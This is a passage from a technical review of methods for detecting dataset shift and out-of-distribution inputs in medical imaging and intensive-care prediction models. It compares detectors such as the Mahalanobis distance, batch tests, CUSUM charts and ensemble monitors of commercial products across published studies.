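The colour of the ink even changed which method did better:

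| Score | AUROC, red ink | AUROC, green, purple or black ink |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.770 | 0.636 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.698 | 0.687 |

Only 22 photographs had red ink and no other colour, so an AUROC of 0.77 has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The paper reports a very small p-value for the difference between red and green ink, but it comes from comparing 25 trained networks that all scored the same photographs, so it doesn't show that the difference would hold for other photographs.

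The colour charts provide more data, with about 950 photographs of charts in lesion-like colours and 1,190 in other colours. Clinics that use red charts might also differ in their cameras or patients, so Anthony and colleagues ran a stricter test by digitally recolouring the charts while keeping their texture. Turning red, orange and yellow charts black lowered the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 0.967 to 0.938. Giving the other charts the colour of a lesion raised it from 0.954 to 0.961. Both changes are in the predicted direction but much smaller than the gap for ink. The test included only charts that covered less than a tenth of the picture, because the detectors found larger ones almost perfectly in any colour.

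Another experiment showed that changing the training data can change how easy the same artefact is to detect. The primary model learned to recognize enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, where the heart looks bright. The artefact was a square covering 1% of the image. As the square went from very bright to very dark, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance fell by 6.3%. Anthony and colleagues then darkened the heart in every training image and trained new models. With these models, dark squares were easier to detect, and AUROC fell by 4.3% as the square went from dark to bright.

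The tests on industrial photographs add little evidence because they used only 18 pills and 16 metal nuts with ink on them, and the paper is inconsistent about whether black or blue ink is closer to the colour of the nuts.

### Why a large change can get a low score

The proposed explanation is that colour mostly affects features that varied a lot in training, and the Mahalanobis distance gives such features little weight. For example, one feature might have a variance of 36 and another a variance of 1. Black ink that moves the first feature by 6 would add 6²/36 = 1 to the score, while red ink that moves the second by only 3 would add 3²/1 = 9.

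To check whether real features behave like this, Anthony and colleagues split the features of a skin classifier into independent directions and ordered them by variance in training. They then measured how well each direction separated artefacts in lesion-like colours from the rest. High-variance directions tended to separate them better (rank correlation 0.47). This supports the explanation, but a correlation of that size does not rule out other causes.

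The results for different kinds of detector are also consistent with this. Scores based on hidden features lost an average of 7.1 percentage points of AUROC when the artefact's colour was unlike a lesion's. Scores based mainly on the classifier's outputs lost an average of only 1.5 points, although many of them were poor detectors in any colour. For the charts, for example, the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC below 0.6 in both colour groups.

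Detection performance also did not closely track the loss of diagnostic accuracy. In a talk on the study, Anthony and colleagues reported diagnostic accuracy of 90.8% on in-distribution photographs and 74.3% on OOD ones. Across the four ink colours, the correlation between lost accuracy and the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was only 0.39, and this estimate is uncertain because there were so few colours.

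### Results for the five external detectors

Anthony and colleagues class five of the detectors as external. Three of these, Deep SVDD, foreign patch interpolation and RealNVP, lost between 10.1 and 13.9 points of AUROC when the colour was unlike a lesion, a larger drop than the typical feature-based score showed. The other two, both diffusion detectors, gained 0.6 and 2.3 points on those colours.

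RealNVP takes its input from the primary model's hidden layers, so it could have inherited that model's focus on the lesion. Deep SVDD and foreign patch interpolation could not have, because they learned from images alone, without diagnostic labels, and nothing in their training particularly favored the lesion. The primary model's focus therefore can't fully explain the effect, and using a separate detector does not by itself prevent it.

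The diffusion detector that scores by mean squared error was the only one of the 40 methods with no loss in any of the three skin tests (ink, charts and recoloured charts). This may be because squared error compares pixels directly and doesn't divide by the variance of any feature. But the two diffusion detectors reached AUROCs of only 0.68 and 0.71 for green, purple and black ink. The other three external detectors ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

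### Attempted remedies

One remedy was to vary the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training photographs at random, so that the primary model would depend less on colour. The results were inconsistent:

| Training | Mahalanobis, red ink | Mahalanobis, other ink | Softmax, red ink | Softmax, other ink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No colour variation | 0.770 | 0.636 | 0.698 | 0.687 |
| Light variation | 0.856 | 0.709 | 0.635 | 0.718 |
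| Heavy variation | 0.873 | 0.752 | 0.584 | 0.717 |

The Mahalanobis distance improved for all colours, but the gap between red and other ink hardly narrowed. The maximum softmax probability got worse at detecting red ink. Heavy variation also lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.5 points.

For the other remedy, Anthony and colleagues used the colour charts to find the five directions in feature space that respond most to the artefact's colour, deleted them, and tested the detectors on ink. The gap narrowed for several feature-based methods, though not for all, so the correction carried over from one kind of artefact to another. The extra computing time was negligible. But developers can only correct a bias they already suspect, because they need examples of artefacts in several colours to find the directions.

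Both remedies change the primary model or its features, so they do not help a hospital that runs Deep SVDD beside a closed product. The hospital could switch to a diffusion detector, but that takes much more computation. The diffusion detector in the study used 100 reconstructions.

### Changing the mix of patients

Koch and colleagues changed which images went into each new batch, without altering the images themselves. They used 130,486 retinal photographs of 31,805 patients from several hospitals. The reference set contained the full mix, and each new batch contained only one group, such as photographs of women or photographs of merely adequate quality. They repeated each comparison many times and counted how often three batch tests raised an alarm.

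The classifier test, which trains a network to tell old images from new ones, did best. The table gives its detection rate after training on 1,000 images from each set, with the kernel test (MMD) for comparison:

| New set contains only | Classifier, 30 test images | Classifier, 100 | Classifier, 500 | Kernel test, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other recorded conditions | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
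| Images of adequate quality | 29% | 81% | 100% | 42% |
| One ethnic group | 63% | 84% | 93% | 100% |
| Women | 7% | 8% | 4% | 18% |

The tests had a false-alarm rate of 5%, so the classifier test detected the all-female set no better than chance. Human experts can't tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph either. With 30,000 training images, the test detected the change 79% of the time, but a single clinic might need years to collect that many.

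For comparison, Koch and colleagues made a set of images too poor in quality to interpret. The reference set contained no such images. All three tests detected this OOD shift every time after training on 100 images, and two of them needed about 50 test images to do so.

The ethnicity results show that detection also depends on how much the mix of patients changes. White patients made up 11% of the training images, and the classifier test needed only 100 training images to detect an all-White set every time. Latin American patients made up 69%, so an all-Latin American set differed much less from the reference. The classifier test needed 2,000 training images to detect that set almost perfectly, and the other two tests failed.

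A detector can also miss a shift because of its own design. When Koch and colleagues replaced the large network in the classifier test with a small four-layer one, the test's detection rate for the change in quality fell from 100% to 18% with the same 500 test images.

### Why a single-case detector cannot see such a shift

In a pure subgroup shift, every new image comes from a group that was already in the reference set. A detector that flags few reference images therefore can't flag many images from a large subgroup:

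share of the subgroup flagged ≤ (share of all reference images flagged) / (subgroup's share of the reference set)

Images of adequate quality made up 40% of the data. A detector that flags 5% of reference images can therefore flag at most 12.5% (5/40) of the adequate ones, which would happen if all its false alarms were adequate images. For women, who made up 60% of the data, the limit is 8.3%. A clinic that sends only adequate images will thus have at least 87.5% of them accepted. These limits apply to any detector whose threshold accepts 95% of reference images, however good it is.

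The limit is weaker for small groups. Native American patients made up 1% of the images, so the detector could in principle flag every image from this group. But it would give the same image the same score whether these patients made up 1% of the clinic's cases or all of them. Noticing the change in the mix would require a batch test, such as counting the flags over many cases.

### Which of these shifts did harm

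Koch and colleagues also measured how well the primary model found disease that needs referral in each group. The model was not good enough for clinical use, with an overall sensitivity of 66%, but the groups can still be compared:

| Group | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All test images | 94% | 66% |
| Women | 94% | 66% |
| Latin American patients | 94% | 66% |
| White patients | 95% | 54% |
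| Native American patients | 88% | 50% |
| Images of excellent quality | 96% | 67% |
| Images of adequate quality | 92% | 66% |

An alarm about the all-female set would have been correct but of little practical use, because sensitivity was also 66% for men. The change to all-White patients was easy to detect and mattered, although accuracy rose slightly. The lowest sensitivity is uncertain because it comes from 261 images, of which only about 37 needed referral if disease was as common among them as in the whole test set.

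The change in quality is harder to interpret. Accuracy was 4 percentage points lower for adequate images than for excellent ones, although sensitivity was nearly the same, at 66% and 67%. The figures imply that about 16% of the adequate images showed disease that needed referral, compared with about 9% of the excellent ones. Because the model missed about a third of these cases in both groups, the difference in prevalence explains roughly half of the accuracy gap. Most of the rest came from eyes that did not need referral, which the model wrongly referred in 3% of adequate images and 1% of excellent ones.

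### Identifying the type of shift

A hospital needs to separate these causes because they require different corrections. If disease has become more common, the hospital can use Bayes' rule to adjust the model's probabilities. If a new scanner is making healthy lungs look cloudier, the same adjustment could make the probabilities less accurate.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, tested whether software can tell the causes of dataset shift apart without new diagnoses. They used chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, and varied the share of patients with disease, the share of women or the share of images from each scanner. In each test they compared two signals, the primary model's outputs and the features from an encoder.

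Output tests and feature tests detected different changes. Output tests were best at detecting changes in prevalence, since more disease means more positive predictions. They detected fewer than 5% of the changes in the share of women among chest X-ray patients. On mammograms from 250 examinations, they detected 25% of the scanner changes, while tests on features from trained encoders detected at least 80%. Feature tests, however, detected fewer than half of the prevalence changes.

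Detection also depended on the encoder. The primary model's encoder was poor at detecting changes in the share of women, probably because its training had favoured features related to disease. Encoders trained on images without labels detected 85% of these changes with 250 test images and all of them with 1,000. One of the best had been trained only on everyday photographs, so a hospital may not need to train its own encoder.

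Roschewitz and colleagues combined the signals in a procedure that starts when either test raises an alarm. Suppose 20% of the reference X-rays show pneumonia.

1. The software estimates the new prevalence from the primary model's outputs, say 40%.
2. It resamples the reference X-rays so that 40% of them show pneumonia, and compares their features with those of the new ones.
3. If the features no longer differ significantly, it reports a prevalence shift.
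4. If they still differ, it reports a covariate shift. It adds a prevalence shift if the outputs differed before the resampling but no longer do.

With 1,000 test images, the procedure correctly identified 95% of prevalence shifts and 85% of mixed ones. With 500 images, or 250 examinations for mammograms, it identified 89% of the scanner and image-source shifts on average. The share of mixed shifts it identified ranged from 75% for one set of chest X-rays, in which the share of women changed, to 100% for the retinal images.

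The procedure cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population, because both count as covariate shifts. It also has no category for concept drift, so if a disease began to look different, the software would either miss the change or mislabel it. The experiments did not measure whether the primary model's accuracy had fallen, so a hospital could use the software's output to decide what kind of change to investigate, but not how urgently.

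### Changing the features without changing the predictions

To test whether an alarm implies harm, Badea and colleagues built an artificial shift that changes a model's features but none of its outputs.

Their construction uses the last layer of a neural network, which turns features into logits with a simple formula:

z = Wh + b

In the equation z = Wh + b, h is the list of features, W contains the weights, b contains constants and z is the list of logits. For example, a small network might have two features and one logit, z = 2h₁ + h₂. Adding 1 to h₁ raises the logit by 2, and subtracting 2 from h₂ lowers it by 2, so making both changes leaves the logit unchanged. The null space of W is the set of all feature changes that have no effect on the logits.

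Any change v can be reduced to its harmless part by subtracting the part that affects the output:

v_null = v − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹Wv

In the small network, W = (2, 1). If v adds 5 to the first feature only, then v = (5, 0), Wv = 10 and WWᵀ = 5. The formula subtracts (10/5)(2, 1) = (4, 2) from v, leaving (1, −2), the change described above.

Real networks allow far more such changes. The two public chest X-ray models in the study each had 1,024 features and 18 outputs. Seven of the outputs, including emphysema and hernia, had weights so close to zero that they were practically constant, and a hospital monitoring them would never see them change. The other 11 depended on 11 directions, so the features could move in the remaining 1,013 without affecting any output.

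Badea and colleagues took the direction in which ordinary features varied most, removed the part that affects the outputs, and added the rest to the features of 2,000 X-rays. They tested three sizes of this change in each of the two models. The feature monitor raised an alarm in all six tests and the output monitor in none. The largest change in any output was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error.

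The feature monitor's readings for these changes fell within the range for ordinary alterations such as blur and noise, so the changes were not unusually large. However, the researchers edited the features directly, and real X-rays may never produce that exact pattern.

They therefore also altered the images themselves in ten ways, including brightness, blur, rotation and a blocked centre, each at three strengths. Over these 30 conditions and both models, the feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. Typically, about 87% of the change in features, measured as squared distance, lay in directions that had no effect on the five diagnoses they analysed. The remaining 13% was over 25 times the share expected from a change in a random direction, so the alterations tended to affect what the model used.

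The study repeated the tests with two other kinds of network, which were better at the diagnostic task. The feature monitor again detected all six changes that did not affect the outputs, and the output monitor again detected none of them.

Feature monitors can also miss some changes. The monitor that Badea and colleagues tested condensed 1,024 features into 64 combinations, and it raised no alarm in six tests when they made a change entirely outside those 64. People can also deliberately evade detectors by altering an input until its score looks ordinary.

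### Detectable, relevant and harmful

Badea and colleagues conclude that an alarm can mean that a shift is detectable, relevant or harmful. A shift is detectable if the monitored data differ measurably from the reference data, relevant if it changes the primary model's outputs, and harmful if it worsens a stated measure of performance. The null-space change was detectable in the features but neither relevant nor harmful.

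A relevant shift can harm a model's performance on some measures but not others. In another test, Badea and colleagues changed the features so that each logit rose by the same amount for every patient. This made the probabilities less accurate but kept the patients in the same order of risk, so the model's own AUROC for each disease did not change.

They then asked which signals could predict the amount of harm from the 30 image conditions. They fitted each signal to nine of the ten kinds of alteration in one model and tested it on the tenth kind in the other. Their main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. The table divides each signal's prediction error by the error from always guessing the average harm, so only values below 1 are useful:

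| Signal | Harm to Brier score | Harm to AUROC | Harm to F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average probabilities | 0.46 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| MMD between probabilities | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| MMD between features | 1.11 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

The change in average probabilities was the best predictor of harm to the Brier score, which is computed from the same probabilities, but was worse than guessing for AUROC and F1. The feature monitor, which had detected almost everything, did not help predict harm to the Brier score but had the lowest error for the other two measures. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of deterioration it cares about before choosing a signal.

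These rankings are less certain than the null-space result, which follows from algebra. The researchers had originally planned only the Brier analysis. Both X-ray models also fell below the study's required average AUROC of 0.75, but the researchers kept them and disclosed the change. With the two better networks, the feature signals did predict harm to the Brier score, though less well than the average probabilities. An error estimator in the style of Amoukou and colleagues predicted harm to the Brier score poorly, but it explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in individual errors, so this was not a fair test of their method.

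Badea and colleagues recommend that the hospital check its scanners, image processing and data routing if only the features have changed. They recommend human review, recalibration or a return to an earlier version of the model only when there is further evidence, such as changed outputs or confirmed diagnoses.

A shift can also be harmful without being detectable in the inputs. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) describes a test on Covertype, a public dataset about forest cover, in which the researchers swapped the labels of two easily confused classes in a region containing 22% of the data. Every input monitor read exactly zero because the inputs were unchanged. A method that also used the labels detected the swap at nine standard deviations.

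## Retrospective studies of hospital scans

In a retrospective study, researchers run the primary model and the detector on archived hospital scans, in date order or site by site, and compare the alarms with diagnoses that doctors have since made. These scans include real changes in the data, along with other changes that happened at the same time. When COVID-19 reached a hospital, for example, its X-rays began to show a new disease, while many patients with other diseases stayed at home. Editing one feature of the images cannot reproduce that combination. The archive also preserves the number of scans per month, so a replay can show how long a batch test has to wait for enough data.

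Nobody acts on the alarms in a retrospective study, so it can't show whether a warning would have changed a diagnosis or whether doctors would have started to ignore the warnings. Archived scans may also be more uniform than the scans a hospital receives each day. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore and colleagues (2024) started with 527,887 chest X-rays and kept 239,235. They excluded side views, images with incomplete records, and images from all but the ten most-used machines. A deployed detector would have to handle images like the ones they excluded.

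### A hospital group before and during COVID-19

The X-rays came from 78,542 adults at a three-site hospital group in Ontario between January 2016 and December 2020. The primary model detects 14 findings, such as pneumonia. Kore and colleagues adapted it to the hospitals with 10,000 X-rays from the first half of 2016. For the COVID-19 test, they compared 500 X-rays from one 30-day period with 500 from a period starting 60 days later, then moved both periods forward and repeated the comparison.

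Kore and colleagues' detectors all use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). One compares image features from an autoencoder, another compares the primary model's 14 outputs, and a third combines the two. During the first COVID-19 wave, the primary model's average AUROC across the findings barely changed. The combined detector raised a late alarm and detected another change when the wave ended. The COVID-19 result is reported only for the combined detector, so it is unclear whether the images or the outputs caused the alarms.

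The test may have caused part of the delay. Fewer patients had X-rays early in the pandemic, so Kore and colleagues had to lengthen the periods until each contained 500 images. The test also compares each period with a recent one, not with the training data from 2016, so it could miss a slow change over several years. They did not correct for repeated testing, so some alarms over the five years could be due to chance.

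The stable AUROC does not prove that the model remained safe. It was averaged over 14 findings, so a fall of 0.14 for one finding would lower it by only 0.01. COVID-19 was not one of the 14, so a model could be scored as fully correct for reporting a lung opacity without recognizing the new disease. The reference labels came from software that read the radiologists' reports. Kore and colleagues warn that a shift can affect such software too, which could hide a real fall in accuracy.

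An earlier study of chest X-rays, *CheXstray* (2022), reached a more hopeful conclusion. It reported that drift signals from image metadata, predicted probabilities and autoencoder features followed AUROC closely enough to be a strong proxy for it. Both findings can be true, because a drift signal can follow AUROC if the tested shifts make the model perform worse. COVID-19 in Ontario apparently did not, at least by the measure used. A correlation found with one set of shifts is therefore weak evidence that the signal will follow AUROC in the next one.

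Kore and colleagues also changed the mix of patients artificially. They used 4,000 X-rays in each set and replaced part of the new set with X-rays from a single group. The combined detector detected the change when patients aged 18 to 35 replaced 5% of the set, but patients over 65 had to replace 30%. Group size explains part of this gap. Young patients made up 6% of the X-rays, so replacing 5% of the set nearly doubles their share, to 11%. Patients over 65 made up 62%, and the same replacement raises their share only to 64%. Group size does not explain everything, because the detectors were better at detecting extra inpatients (57% of patients) than extra outpatients (19%).

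In these tests, the combined detector usually did better than the image detector, and the output detector was nearly as sensitive as the combined one. A hospital whose product returns probabilities might therefore detect many such changes without an image encoder. By contrast, Badea and colleagues' feature monitor raised far more alarms than their output monitor. Their tests altered the images themselves and used features from the primary model rather than an autoencoder.

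The test was more sensitive with more images. When Kore and colleagues added men to sets of 500 X-rays, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even when the added men made up half the set. With 4,000 X-rays, it fell below 0.05 once they made up 40%. After the exclusions, the archive contains about 4,000 X-rays per month, so a large hospital group would need about a month to collect enough for this test, and a hospital with a tenth of the volume would need about ten months. COVID-19 triggered an alarm with only 500 X-rays, which suggests that it changed the images much more than an influx of men would.

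Kore and colleagues argue that such alarms are useful even when measured accuracy has not changed, because the measurement may be out of date. Suppose 90% of a hospital's patients are men, and an auditor checks the model's alerts for 90 men and 10 women each month. If the alerts are wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, the auditor finds an error rate of about 9%. Then the patient mix changes to 90% women, but the auditor keeps checking 90 men and 10 women. The audit still gives about 9%, although the true rate has risen to about 19%. With an alarm for changes in the patient mix, the auditor would know to change the sample.

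### Control charts on a simulated stream

A monthly test is too slow for some faults, such as a routing error that sends the wrong kind of image to the model. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) combines single-image scores with control charts to find such faults within days. The team, mostly from a research office of the FDA, arranged real public images into simulated 60-day streams of 100 images per day. They acknowledge the simulated timing as a limitation.

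The detector measures how similar an image's features are to the average features of the training images. It flags an image whose score lies more than three standard deviations from the training mean.

| Ordinary images | OOD images | OOD images caught | Ordinary images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal CT slices | CT slices in other directions | 98% | 12% to 15% |
| Adult chest X-rays | CT, MRI, ultrasound and bone X-rays | 98% | 1% |
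| Adult chest X-rays | Children's chest X-rays | 85% | 15% |
| Adult chest X-rays | Chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital | 85% | 17% |

The detector in the first row had the advantage of learning from labelled examples of both kinds of slice. A hospital facing an unexpected fault would have no labelled examples of that fault. An autoencoder on the same task caught only about 1% of the OOD slices.

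The three-standard-deviation rule flagged between 1% and 17% of ordinary images, compared with the about 0.3% expected if the scores followed a Gaussian distribution. A threshold set at a percentile of the scores of held-out images would have kept the rate closer to its target.

The children's X-rays came from a different collection than the adult ones, so the detector may have responded to differences in equipment as well as age. It flagged the Spanish hospital's X-rays at the same rate, 85%, so its result on the children's X-rays is weak evidence that it can recognize children. Zamzmi and colleagues warn against assuming that the patients' age caused an alarm.

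For the CT stream, they kept the share of OOD slices at 0% to 1% in the first month and raised it to 3% to 5% in the second. A CUSUM chart, which adds up small deviations, raised an alarm after two days. A simpler chart that checked each day's average separately raised one on day 34, and most later days stayed just inside its limits. The comparison may be unfair to the simpler chart, because the paper describes the chart's limits as based on the spread of single images, but an average of 100 independent images varies only a tenth as much.

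The CUSUM chart's speed also depends on its allowance for ordinary noise. In an earlier version of the study, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024) raised the allowance from 0.10 to 0.75. The detection delay for CT slices grew from two days to four, and there were no false alarms at any setting.

The CUSUM chart reacted quickly when children's X-rays entered the adult stream, but it had also raised false alarms before the change. Zamzmi and colleagues suggest that the false alarms arose partly because some older children's X-rays look like adult ones. That resemblance would better explain why the detector might miss children's X-rays. A more likely cause of the false alarms is that the detector flags 15% of ordinary adult X-rays.

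The study did not measure whether any diagnostic model made more mistakes on the flagged images. Several of the same researchers later studied that question in Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026), *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*, which applies CUSUM charts to a model's performance.

### How many alarms are right

When OOD scans are rare, most of the scans a detector flags are ordinary. If 10 of 1,000 scans are OOD, a detector that catches 95% of them and flags 5% of the rest will flag 59 scans on average, about 16% of which are OOD.

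In general, if a share π of scans is OOD, and the detector flags a share s of OOD scans and a share f of ordinary ones, then

share of flags that are right = πs / [πs + (1 − π)f]

With s fixed at 95%, the result depends strongly on both π and f:

| OOD scans per 1,000 | Flags right if f = 5% | Flags right if f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 9% |
| 10 | 16% | 49% |
| 100 | 68% | 91% |

Zamzmi and colleagues' detector has the same AUROC in every row. If 1% of the X-rays in an adult clinic came from children, only about 5% of its flags would be correct. If 1% of the images were instead another kind, such as CT slices, about half of its flags would be correct.

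A detector can correctly flag a scan as OOD even when the primary model reads that scan correctly. Suppose the model is wrong on 30% of OOD scans and 5% of ordinary ones. The 59 flagged scans then contain about five errors, and the 941 unflagged scans contain about 47. A radiologist who reviewed only the flagged scans would find about a tenth of the errors.

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, replayed past chest X-rays through two closed commercial products at two British National Health Service hospital trusts. At one trust, an input detector flagged 78 of 898 X-rays. The method sets its threshold slightly above the 90th percentile of the scores, so a rate of about this size was built in. The same 898 X-rays were also the reference set, so the detector picked out the most unusual ones but could not have detected that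 the whole set was unusual.

Most of the flagged X-rays had poor positioning, implants or artefacts, which staff could sometimes correct by repeating the X-ray. However, the sampling plan called for about 400 X-rays in each of several categories, including images with visible artefacts, so such faults were probably common among the unflagged X-rays too. Luis and colleagues did not check whether the products made more mistakes on the flagged images. They have no input results for the other trust because the software deleted that trust's raw monitoring data after 30 days, before anyone had extracted them.

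### A second opinion on a closed product

The brain-bleed monitor of Fang and colleagues looks for likely errors directly, by counting how many of its five networks agree with the FDA-cleared product. The 2,919 head scans in the test divide as follows:

| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agree with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 |

The product detected bleeding in 783 of the 1,315 scans that showed it, a sensitivity of 60%. It correctly cleared 96% of the scans without bleeding. Most of its 592 errors were missed bleeds, as were 117 of the 138 errors on which all five networks agreed with it.

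The monitor flags a "bleeding" answer when no more than two networks agree with it, and a "no bleeding" answer when none do. To estimate the benefit, Fang and colleagues assumed that radiologists would correct every flagged error. They resampled the scans to imitate settings in which 30%, 15% or 5% of scans show bleeding. For "bleeding" answers, accuracy improved by 4.7%, 11% and 38%, respectively, relative to its starting level, with false-alarm rates of 0.89%, 0.45% and 0.14%. For "no bleeding" answers, the relative improvements were 3.4%, 1.4% and 0.41%, with false-alarm rates of 1.1%, 1.3% and 1.4%.

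These percentages are hard to compare because they have different bases. The improvements are relative to the product's accuracy on one type of answer, while the false-alarm rates appear to be shares of all scans. The approximate counts per 10,000 scans, worked out from the published figures, are easier to compare:

| Scans with bleeding | "Bleeding" answers: errors flagged | "Bleeding" answers: correct ones flagged | "No bleeding" answers: errors flagged | "No bleeding" answers: correct ones flagged |
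|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 84 | 89 | 229 | 110 |
| 15% | 98 | 45 | 115 | 130 |
| 5% | 113 | 14 | 37 | 140 |

This is the same base-rate effect as with OOD scans. When only 5% of scans show bleeding, more than half of the product's "bleeding" answers are wrong, so a flag on one of them usually finds an error. About 98% of its "no bleeding" answers are right, so most flags on those are unnecessary. When 30% of scans show bleeding, the monitor flags about as many correct "bleeding" answers as wrong ones, a less favourable result than it seems from the 4.7% improvement and 0.89% false-alarm rate.

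The low-prevalence rows are probably the most relevant to routine work. At Fang and colleagues' own hospital, 35% of inpatient head scans showed bleeding, compared with 9% of outpatient scans and 7% of emergency scans. *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues) covers 332,809 head scans from 37 American radiology practices. The commercial product in use there flagged 13,569 of them, or 4%.

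A hospital might still accept 140 unnecessary reviews to find 37 missed bleeds, since a missed bleed can be fatal and a review takes a radiologist some time. Fang and colleagues compare the percentages without giving missed bleeds any extra weight.

A more serious weakness is that the monitor flags only about a fifth of the missed bleeds, roughly 100 of the 532 in the study, judging from the published figures. It gave its highest confidence rating to 117 others, because all five networks had missed them too. Fang and colleagues warn that unanimous agreement on a wrong answer could give clinicians false confidence. A radiologist who reads highly rated scans less carefully might miss bleeds they would otherwise have found.

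The benefit also depends on how many errors the product makes. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* describes another brain-bleed detector, which found 294 of 314 bleeds in 2,960 scans and raised 101 false alarms. If 5% of scans showed bleeding, a product with that sensitivity would miss about 32 bleeds in 10,000 scans. A monitor that flagged a fifth of those missed bleeds would find about six and could still cause more than a hundred unnecessary reviews.

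### Disagreement and unfamiliarity

In 281 scans that Fang and colleagues examined in detail, blood volume was the best predictor of agreement when bleeding was present. This fits the earlier point that the ensemble measures disagreement, not unfamiliarity, since the networks can disagree about a small bleed even when its type is familiar.

Conversely, a new scanner might change every image without making the networks disagree, in which case only an OOD detector would raise an alarm. For scans without bleeding, the best predictors of agreement included the patient's age and the rotation of the image, so disagreement and OOD detection would probably flag some of the same scans. The study did not run an OOD detector on the same scans, so it cannot show how many of the 138 unanimous errors one would have caught.

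The networks also tend to make similar errors. All five learned from the same public collection of head scans, and Fang and colleagues do not know whether the product's developer used it too. The unanimous errors mostly involved very faint bleeds or features that closely resembled bleeding. The researchers suggest training future networks on artificial examples of such cases.

### Labels and patient groups

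A hospital may not need to label all 18,370 of the ensemble's training scans. The benefit of adding more began to level off at about 10,000. Carey reports in *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model* that the monitor came close to its best performance with 4,592. When 5% of scans showed bleeding, small networks trained on 918 scans did best, possibly because larger networks trained on all the data had adapted too closely to its 41% share of scans with bleeding.

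A hospital would need new labels and a new ensemble for each task. An ensemble trained to find bleeding cannot check a product that looks for strokes on the same scans. One OOD detector could cover both products if the hospital used the same reference scans for both. Fang and colleagues suggest using language models to extract labels from old radiology reports. This would save work, but mistakes in the reports or the extraction would end up in the training data.

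Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) report in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* that the monitor's performance also differed by patients' gender, age and race, but their brief gives no figures. They think the likely causes are too few training scans from some groups or differences between the training and test populations. Kore and colleagues likewise found that their batch detectors were more sensitive to an increase in younger patients than to an increase in older ones. If a product and its monitor were both trained on too few scans from the same group, the monitor would be least reliable for that group, where the product most needs checking.

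## Retrospective studies of patient records

A prediction from a patient record is often about the future, such as whether a patient will die within two weeks, so the hospital must wait to find out whether it was right. Treatment can also change the outcome in the meantime, so a useful warning may count as an error. In contrast, classifying a mole with software doesn't affect whether it is malignant, and a dermatologist can usually check the result soon afterwards.

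The inputs are also harder to compare than pixels, which all measure brightness, because a record mixes ages, laboratory values, diagnosis codes and yes-or-no answers. Developers often put these on one scale by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, but this makes rare conditions look extreme. Suppose 1% of the training patients have had a transplant. A "yes" then lies 9.9 standard deviations from the mean and adds 99 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, if the features are uncorrelated. A potassium level four standard deviations above the mean, which may be an emergency, adds only 16.

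Missing tests in a record are informative too, because doctors order tests for a reason. In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts whether patients leaving intensive care will die or return within a week. In the version trained at an Amsterdam university hospital, the most influential feature was whether anyone had measured creatine kinase-MB, an enzyme released by damaged heart muscle. The model used only the presence of the test because one of the three hospitals recorded the enzyme as mass and another as activity.

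Most software has to fill in missing results. If it uses the median, a patient with ten missing results gets ten typical ones, which can make the record look more ordinary than the patient is. The three hospitals also recorded measurements at different frequencies, probably out of local habit, and Dam and colleagues note that autoencoders are sensitive to such differences.

### Near and far patients in intensive care

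The comparison of detectors in Azizmalayeri's thesis takes its numbers from *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023), which tested seven separately trained detectors and 17 internal scores on two public collections of intensive-care records. eICU supplied 54,826 patients from many hospitals, and MIMIC-IV supplied 18,180 from a single hospital in Boston. The primary models predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data.

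In the far-OOD tests, one collection was treated as ordinary and the other as OOD. In the near-OOD tests, the detectors were trained on one group of patients in a collection and had to flag the other patients in it. The table gives AUROC for two external detectors and two internal scores. The Mahalanobis distance uses features from a residual network, and the maximum softmax probability comes from a simpler network.

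| Ordinary patients | OOD patients | Autoencoder | Normalizing flow | Mahalanobis distance | Maximum softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | MIMIC-IV | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| MIMIC-IV | eICU | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| eICU, White | Other ethnic groups | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| eICU, over 70 | Younger | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| MIMIC-IV, heart unit | Other units | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
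| MIMIC-IV, over 70 | Younger | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that the far-OOD problem appears to be almost solved. But the features included the number of times staff took each measurement, so a detector could have separated the two collections by staff recording habits rather than by differences between patients. *STREAM*, which groups intensive-care patients by physiological state, had to correct for systematic measurement differences before applying a model built on eICU to MIMIC-IV.

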